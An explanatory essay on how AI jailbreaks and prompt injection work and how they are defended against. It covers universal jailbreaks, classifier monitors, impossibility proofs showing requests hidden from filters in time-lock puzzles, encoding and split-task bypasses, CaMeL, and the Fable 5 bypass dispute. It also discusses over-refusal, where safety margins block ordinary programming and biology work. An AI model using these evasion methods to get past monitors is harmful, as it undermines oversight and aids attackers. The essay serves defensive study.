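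OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports what happened with the best jailbreak the search produced. OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws, and required it to keep working across hundreds of steps:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
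| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's abilities, unlike the jailbreaks Anthropic tried on Opus 4. The safeguards stopped most attempts to use it even before OpenAI knew about it, and all attempts afterwards.

The 0% applies only to that one attack. In every round of testing, the UK Institute's experts found other universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, and these also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, and the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

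Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers had the edge, but comparing 700,000 GPU-hours with a few hours of human work could exaggerate it, because the Institute's experts had a great deal of help. They could read the exact policy the monitor enforced and follow its reasoning as it judged each request, and they learned immediately which requests it had flagged. Criminals using the public product would have none of this, so they would probably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

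OpenAI gave similar access to four private testing groups for more than a month and fixed everything they found before launch. Testing with inside knowledge is the best way to find weaknesses, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues give. It also makes jailbreak times hard to compare with earlier ones, because testers given more information will jailbreak the same safeguards faster.

### Why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks

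A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful steps and its misses are independent, an attacker would get five harmful steps in a row past it about once in 3,000 tries, and a hundred essentially never. OpenAI makes a similar argument for worrying less about jailbreaks that work on only one task.

A universal jailbreak undermines this argument because the monitor's misses are no longer independent. Whatever got the first step past the monitor will probably work for later steps too. An attacker with such a jailbreak can carry out the whole task, as the Institute's experts did.

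The 80% is close to a real figure. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's complete monitoring system caught 80.6% of harmful cyber material and 94.8% of harmful biological material. The higher rate for biology fits the Institute's finding that biology is easier to defend.

### Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an outside bounty programme in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. An external partner also sent the model harmful single-message cyber requests, with and without 30 published jailbreak methods, and the model complied with none.

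The UK Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its short first test. This is consistent with the 1,000 hours, for the same reason that experts outside Anthropic's earlier bounty succeeded where its participants hadn't.

Within days, outsiders reported ways past the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report led to a US government order that took the model offline for over two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could produce the same demonstration.

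A researcher also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks something within that margin, such as help with routine security work. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by June 30 to be minor and knew of no universal one. This is the company's judgement of its own product, though US government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

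Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests.

The company 0DIN, which makes a tool for testing AI models, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. Because 0DIN ran a catalogue of known attacks, the counts are decent evidence that copying an old jailbreak works less often than it used to, but little evidence of how hard it is to invent a new one.

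### Some of the gain comes from refusing more

A company can always make a model harder to jailbreak by blocking more requests. A model that refused everything would be perfectly secure. Comparing two models' resistance therefore means little without also comparing which harmless requests they refuse.

Fable 5's classifiers covered nearly all of biology and chemistry at launch, and a wide range of cybersecurity topics. They redirected at least one request to a weaker model in just under 5% of sessions. The classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which covered only the most dangerous weapons topics, refused 0.05% of requests. A session can include many requests, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the newer safeguards clearly interrupt far more people. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on the largest version of GPT-5.6 block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity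 as earlier ones, with some disruption for legitimate users.

The final Constitutional Classifiers are better evidence of real progress because they were harder to break than the first system, refused fewer requests, and cost less to run.

Training the model itself seems to have contributed less until recently. With the classifiers switched off, GPT-5.6 resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used new training methods for GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6, including in long tasks. OpenAI bases this on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. It also checked Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

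Not every model gets outside testing before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK Institute test it first. In 2025, Anthropic gave British and American government testers early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers, and changed its defences in response to what they found. The Institute can still test a model after release, but any weakness it finds will already be in a product that people are using.

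### Where jailbreaking is still quick

More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its monitor doesn't.

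The Institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put in, which varies a great deal. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took half an hour on one recent model and about ten times as long on a recent model from another company. An attacker who doesn't need the best model can choose a poorly defended one.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. The Institute needed 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. Users can also cheaply remove the refusals that the maker trained into an open-weight model and run it without any separate classifier. The maker can fix a jailbreak in the next release but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

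## Can jailbreaks be ruled out by design?

Refusal training and classifiers try to stop a model from giving dangerous answers that it can still produce. The programming language Rust rules out most memory errors by design, because its rules are exact enough for a compiler to check. Nobody has found an equivalent for jailbreaks, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will. Design helps much more against prompt injection, a related attack that relies on planted instructions.

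### What a proof needs

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* starts from the premise that you can't define a flaw without knowing what the flawless program would have done. Dullien describes the intended program as a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The real program, running on a real computer, can enter many more states. Dullien calls a state "weird" if an error leads to it and it matches nothing in the intended machine. The attacker's next inputs then work like instructions for an unintended machine, and an exploit is a sequence of those instructions that breaks a security rule.

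Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. The security rule is that an attacker can't do better than guessing among about 4.3 billion possible passwords. The attacker can pause the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its main memory.

Dullien wrote the server in two ways. In one version, each record holds the location of the next. An attacker who flips a single bit can make this version treat part of one record as another record, and can then get a secret out. The other version keeps its records in a plain table and searches it from the top every time. Dullien proved that anything an attacker could achieve against the table by flipping a bit, they could achieve by sending at most 10,000 extra messages instead. Even if all 10,000 were guesses at the password, the attacker would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding it.

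The proof depends on exact statements of what the server should do, what counts as a breach, and what the attacker can do. Most software has no complete description of what it should do. Memory-safe languages avoid this problem because their rules are the same for every program. A compiler can reject code that uses freed memory whether the program is a browser or a game.

### "Harmful" depends on who is asking

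The equivalent rule for an AI model would be that it never gives a harmful answer. But the same explanation of a software flaw may help an engineer or a thief, so no one can tell from the text alone whether it is harmful. A company could write an exact rule, such as a list of forbidden words, but people can express the same idea in other words. Anthropic's rules for its classifiers are in plain English, so applying them takes judgement.

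Dullien's idea of weird states doesn't carry over well to language models either. Developers train a model on examples and never write down a complete description of how it should behave. A jailbroken model is also still working normally, so a defender has no faulty state to look for.

### Three arguments against complete filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter that judges the meaning of text can't be complete. One of their arguments is about programs:

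1. A model can read and write programs.
2. Whether a program is acceptable depends on what it does when it runs.
3. By Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property (leaving aside properties that all programs have or none do).
4. So no filter can judge every program correctly.

Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is still hard.

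A stronger reply is that Rice's theorem applies to memory errors too, and Rust's compiler handles this by accepting only programs it can verify. It rejects the rest, including some that would have run safely. A filter could likewise block every program it can't confirm is harmless. Programmers put up with these false rejections because Rust's rules are precise, so they can usually rewrite the code to satisfy them, but someone whose harmless question is refused has no such rules to follow.

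The next argument is about codes:

1. A capable model can encode its answer in whatever way the user describes.
2. To someone who can decode it, an encoded dangerous answer is as dangerous as the original.
3. The filter doesn't know which codes the user can decode.
4. So any output might be a dangerous answer in code, and the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

This argument assumes that the model can encode accurately. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes, but that access to tools for running code could remove this limitation. The argument also covers only filters that look at the output. The user has to describe the encoding to the model, and a filter that also reads the request may detect that description. If the description is a program, the filter again has to judge a program, though it could refuse such requests.

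Their last argument applies however well a filter understands text. Some forbidden tasks can be divided into parts that are harmless on their own. A user could ask for each part in a separate conversation and then combine the answers. This defeats any filter that judges each conversation separately, but the user has to know how to divide the task and combine the results, so it helps experts more than novices. Monitoring accounts over time makes the attack harder, unless the attacker spreads the requests over many accounts.

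Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should use ordinary computer security tools, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Anthropic and OpenAI now do both. A company could also restrict a model to answers from an approved list. This would be much safer, but the model would be of little use for anything not on the list.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

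Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to make a different argument. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working together. A well-known version uses the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, one after another.

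Take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring ten times gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The exponent is 2^10, or 1,024, and the maker can replace it with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. If t were a trillion, the solver would need a trillion squarings, but the maker's exponent would still be below 60. (Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.)

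The argument about filters then goes as follows:

1. Time-lock puzzles exist.
2. The filter does much less computation than the model it protects.
3. The filter has to let harmless prompts through, and these vary a great deal.
4. An attacker can lock a harmful request in a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the wording of a prompt that looks harmless.
5. The model has time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but the filter doesn't, and can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

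Step 5 needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues constructed such a model mathematically and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They therefore proved that a fast prompt filter can't protect some models, which is much weaker than proving it for the models people use. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

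The assumption that filters do less computation than the model is more realistic, since companies want filters that are cheap to run. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter itself trustworthy.

However, a filter that uses little compute can draw on the model's internals. Anthropic's first check, for example, reuses the main model's internal activity, which might contain some trace of a hidden request the model had just decoded. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out this design, though nobody has proved that such a check would catch every jailbreak.

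Ball and colleagues have a similar result for filters that check answers, and this one holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. But the result assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. Detailed instructions for making a weapon would usually be easier to recognise as harmful.

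### A filter can be incomplete and still useful

Neither set of proofs gives a minimum or maximum for how much work a jailbreak takes. Under both, a filter that fails after ten seconds and one that fails after ten years are equally incomplete. The proofs are therefore arguments against the idea that jailbreaks can be ruled out for every attacker, but they leave open whether a filter could make jailbreaks not worthwhile for most attackers.

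A filter can also block more attacks if its owner accepts more false refusals, but when attacks are rare, the false refusals can far outnumber them. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful (an invented figure) and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every harmful request, it blocks about 100 harmless ones for each. A company might accept this for dangerous biology, but probably not for programming.

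Dullien gives a reason to prefer defences that catch many attacks at once. Blocking one exploitation technique is like removing one expression from a programming language. The attacker has to find another way to do the same thing, but may then be able to reuse that workaround in every later attack on that target. Training a model to refuse one known jailbreak has the same weakness.

### Prompt injection has a different victim

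Users write jailbreaks themselves, but they are usually the victims of prompt injections. For example, if a company asks an AI model to score job applications, an applicant could hide text in their CV instructing the model to approve the application. The danger grows when the model works as an agent, meaning it can also use tools, such as those for sending emails or making payments.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form that the database then runs as an instruction. The attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. They are now rare, largely because parameterised queries send the instruction and the user's data to the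 database separately, so the database never treats the data as an instruction.

Prompt injection resembles this mistake, but a language model cannot enforce such a boundary. It receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model may still follow them.

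David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model and should instead limit what the whole system can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For instance, a model reading an email from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

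### How CaMeL keeps outside text away from the plan

In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't use tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, so it can use the output without reading it.

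This design doesn't fully protect the data that the plan uses. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes can't add a new step to the plan, but may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker. Control-flow integrity has the same weakness, since it doesn't prevent data-only attacks.

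Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses both problems. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, before the agent reads any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the address gets the email's tags.
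4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might send an email to a known address but ask the user about an unfamiliar one.

CaMeL defends against prompt injection by restricting what outside text can affect, whatever the text contains, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. This is possible because the user's request provides a usable statement of what the agent is meant to do. Defences against jailbreaks have no such statement to work from.

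### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but found a higher cost. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others:

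| Test | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Effect on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 0% | completion fell from 63.5% to 30.0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | completion fell by 21.6 percentage points |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 only | 0.75% | 0% | completion fell by 13.4 percentage points |

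Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks and harmless tasks on separate benchmarks. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results show only the benefit of protecting the plan.

Much of the loss of usefulness comes from having to plan in advance. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before choosing its next step, while CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program to handle output it hasn't seen. Stronger models generally do this better. But some requests, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", can't be planned without reading the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that an email assistant should lose little usefulness from a fixed plan, because outside messages seldom need to change its steps.

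The last row of the table weakens the commercial case for CaMeL. The two strongest models already resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so a company would give up 13 tasks in every 100 for a very small measured benefit. Software makers rejected memory defences with smaller drawbacks. However, the attacks on these models came from a fixed list, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL doesn't mean it would resist stronger ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found CaMeL the most effective overall, though it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

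CaMeL can fail to protect the plan when agents work together. One agent may include outside text in a message to another, and the second agent then treats the whole message as a request from its user. All the attacks that still succeeded in the multi-agent tests worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send instructions and outside data separately, much as parameterised queries do. No attacks succeeded after the change, but performance on harmless tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points.

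Tags can also miss information that leaks through which steps the agent takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a plan that takes one of two branches depending on an answer drawn from private notes. Someone who can see which branch the agent took learns something about their contents, even if the agent never sends the notes anywhere.

How much of CaMeL a developer adopts also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that only checked the commands agents gave to a computer, and found that it hardly changed the success rate of attacks, but this result doesn't apply to the full system. The full system needs somebody to write and maintain its security policies, and Willison worries that people who are repeatedly asked for approval will start approving everything.

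None of this helps against jailbreaks, where the attack is the user's own request. CaMeL treats that request as trusted and protects it from interference by anyone else.

### The case for principled design

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares patching jailbreaks to the long contest over memory errors. Safety training usually comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, so it resembles security added to a finished system. A short phrase telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until defenders design models for security from the start.

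They give NASA as an example of what careful engineering can do. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, on a 400,000-line program to get the rate down to 0.01, which means about four bugs in the whole program instead of at least 6,000. But NASA's engineers could say fairly exactly what their program was supposed to do.

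For AI, one proposal is to have a model produce a mathematical proof that its planned action is safe, which a simple program then checks. People would need to trust the checker but not the model. It is difficult to specify what the proof should prove. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems people care about involve things like human intentions, which are hard to express formally. They also discuss systems that estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and avoid the action if that probability is too high. A classifier with a threshold already does something similar, but without a proven limit on how wrong its estimate can be.

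Their prediction was too pessimistic about patching in one respect. Experts can still jailbreak the best-defended models, but it now takes them hours instead of minutes, mostly because companies have built better classifiers.

### Removing the knowledge

A company could instead leave dangerous material out of a model's training. If a model has never learned how to do something and can't work it out, no wording of the request will get it to explain. The company doesn't have to judge who is asking or why. Leaving the material out is the closest equivalent to using a memory-safe language, and it is especially useful for open-weight models, because removing a model's refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

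Leaving material out of a model's training data is a weaker form of exclusion than Rust's. Users can train an open-weight model on the missing material, or give a model the relevant documents. A capable model may also work out what it was never taught. And people who need the knowledge for defence can't get it from the model either.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. It had reason to want more than refusals, because its previous model, Kimi K3, helped with exploit development and cyberattacks in a joint British and American government test, and its safeguards didn't stop it (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

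Moonshot cut material about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled its failure rate, but the older Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the cut removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

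Even that may overstate the protection, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, two tries with the 81% model would succeed about 96% of the time, more often than one try with the 90.5% model. The weaker model probably can't do some tasks at all, so retrying would help less than this calculation suggests.

The result doesn't show what removing hacking material more thoroughly could achieve. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills and behaviour. If Moonshot cut material only from that stage, the new model would still have started with whatever the base had learned about hacking.

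Hacking may also be especially hard to remove, since Claude Mythos Preview became good at it without specific training. A company can leave out every example of an exploit and still teach much of the skill by training a model to find and fix bugs. Removal may work better for dangerous biology, where an attacker may need specific facts and laboratory procedures that a model couldn't easily infer from the rest of its training.

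## When is a jailbreak worth an attacker's effort?

A jailbreak is worth only what it adds to the other tools an attacker could use, so whether it is worth the effort depends partly on what those tools can do. An attacker who takes a week to get past a well-defended model's safeguards gains nothing if an open-weight model would have written the same code straight away.

### Subtracting the next-best tool

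In the cost test, an attack pays when N(pV − u) is more than D, which compares attacking with doing nothing. But an attacker may be able to go after the same targets with another tool, succeeding with probability p₀ at a cost of u₀ per target. Developing a jailbreak then makes sense only if

N[(p − p₀)V − (u − u₀)] > D

With the jailbroken model, p is the chance of success and u is the cost per target. The extra successes must be worth enough to cover any extra cost per target, such as replacing banned accounts, and then the cost of developing the jailbreak.

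Suppose a gang makes $5,000 from each success, and a jailbreak costs it $90,000 in an expert's time. With the jailbroken model, it succeeds 70% of the time and spends $150 per target (all invented figures). Here is how the alternative changes the sum:

| Best alternative | Its success rate | Its cost per target | What the jailbreak adds per target | Targets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | $3,350 | 27 |
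| A weak open-weight model | 50% | $50 | $900 | more than 100 |
| A better open-weight model | 65% | $50 | $150 | more than 600 |
| An equally good open-weight model | 70% | $50 | −$100 | no number is enough |

The jailbreak works equally well in all four rows. In the last row, the gang shouldn't use it even if someone gives it away.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic uses much the same comparison in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published in early July 2026 and is developing with partners in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

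A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The axes correspond roughly to parts of the cost test:

| Axis | What it measures | Part of the cost test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | the extra value per target |
| Breadth | how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on | N |
| Ease of weaponisation | how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | u |
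| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | D |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops, however famous or easy to use the jailbreak is. The last row of the gang's table shows why this rule makes sense.

For scores above zero, the scale adds its ratings together, while the cost test multiplies. A published jailbreak that helps slightly with many tasks could therefore score about the same as a secret one that helps a lot with a single task, though the two would suit very different attackers. Anthropic lets graders raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already helped someone find a critical flaw in widely used software.

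Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces the same output today is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a hypothetical public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

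### What the scoring of software flaws got wrong

Software companies have long rated flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Oracle lists Log4Shell at 10.0. That base score doesn't fall when the flaw becomes well known, and it shouldn't, because a server that nobody has updated is just as easy to take over as before. Anthropic's scale instead rates how much help an attacker gets from the model.

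CVSS also shows how people can misuse a severity score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its deadlines for fixes on CVSS and now uses a decision process that takes such facts into account.

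Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same problem. The same jailbreak matters far more if the model can operate a company's servers than if it answers customers' questions about deliveries.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that AI companies grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, and have a reason to grade them low because a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation.

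### How one bypass took Fable 5 offline

The scale came out of a dispute over the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, and Anthropic between them give this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations |
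| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, just after 5 p.m. | the Commerce Department requires government approval before any foreign national uses either model |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic finishes switching off both models for everyone |
| June 26 | the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
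| June 30 | the government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

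Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the fixes.

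Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work. She thinks no company can remove the ability without making its model worse at fixing software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic called the bypass minor from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaws in the demonstration as few, simple and already known. Anthropic also argues that if the whole industry had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

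### What the government feared

In its letter, the Commerce Department warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also described the bypass as much more serious than Anthropic did, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency checked Amazon's findings and agreed that users could remove the safeguards.

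Commerce Department undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed it and said the rules didn't require them to.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the company responded. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that in their first call officials demanded it withdraw the model within 90 minutes but gave no details. The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other after a dispute over military use of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration's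 hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision (CyberScoop).

The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's report demonstrated. Several weaker models found the same flaws, so the bypass added almost no capability in that demonstration. But known and planted flaws are a poor test of what else a bypass makes possible. The same technique could still get Fable 5 to find flaws no other model can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, while the government hasn't published the evaluation Kessler mentioned.

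Both sides were making a similar comparison. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration didn't consider other companies' models a threat because they didn't pass the bar Mythos had set. The two sides disagreed over whether the bypass let ordinary users past that bar.

### The price of a safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, and its classifiers treat each differently:

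| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | writing ransomware | block it |
| High-risk dual use | testing a client's defences by attacking them | block it until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | debugging, installing updates | allow it |

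The blocked requests in the lower two groups are the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users were complaining about it before the suspension, according to The Decoder. The new classifier then caught more routine programming as well. Resilient Cyber's writer was moved to a weaker model after asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

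In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can carry on with other models.

Flagged cyber requests go to a weaker model (Opus 4.8 at the time), so attackers and wrongly blocked users both lose the difference between the two models. That loss is small on easy tasks, which both models do well. On hard tasks, the block protects a great deal, but it also does the most harm to security engineers who needed the better model.

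Better classifiers can block fewer harmless questions. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic preferred releasing it early to waiting for a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

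The remaining blocks mostly affect professionals. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, since the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

### Letting trusted people in

If a company can't tell from the text of a request whether the request is harmful, it can check who is asking. Anthropic gives selected cyber defenders Mythos 5, and has since added a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology safeguards. Such programmes let a company keep strict safeguards for unverified users without blocking every professional.

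They also let attackers get in without a jailbreak, by using a stolen password or a dishonest employee at an approved organisation. Herrera and Nolan report that Glasswing began with 12 organisations and then added about 40. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more, followed by about 50 others. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request, according to a source close to Anthropic. Some press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

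A long list is hard to keep secure even if every organisation on it is careful. If each of 160 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year (an invented figure), there is about an 80% chance that at least one will. Software exploits have also leaked this way. For example, a manager at Trenchant sold its hacking tools to a Russian broker.

### Defenders can watch jailbreaks happen

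Someone developing an iPhone exploit can buy a phone and test the exploit on it in private for months. Apple may learn nothing until the exploit reaches a victim. A hosted AI model runs on its maker's computers, so an attacker has to test a jailbreak there, and the maker can see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

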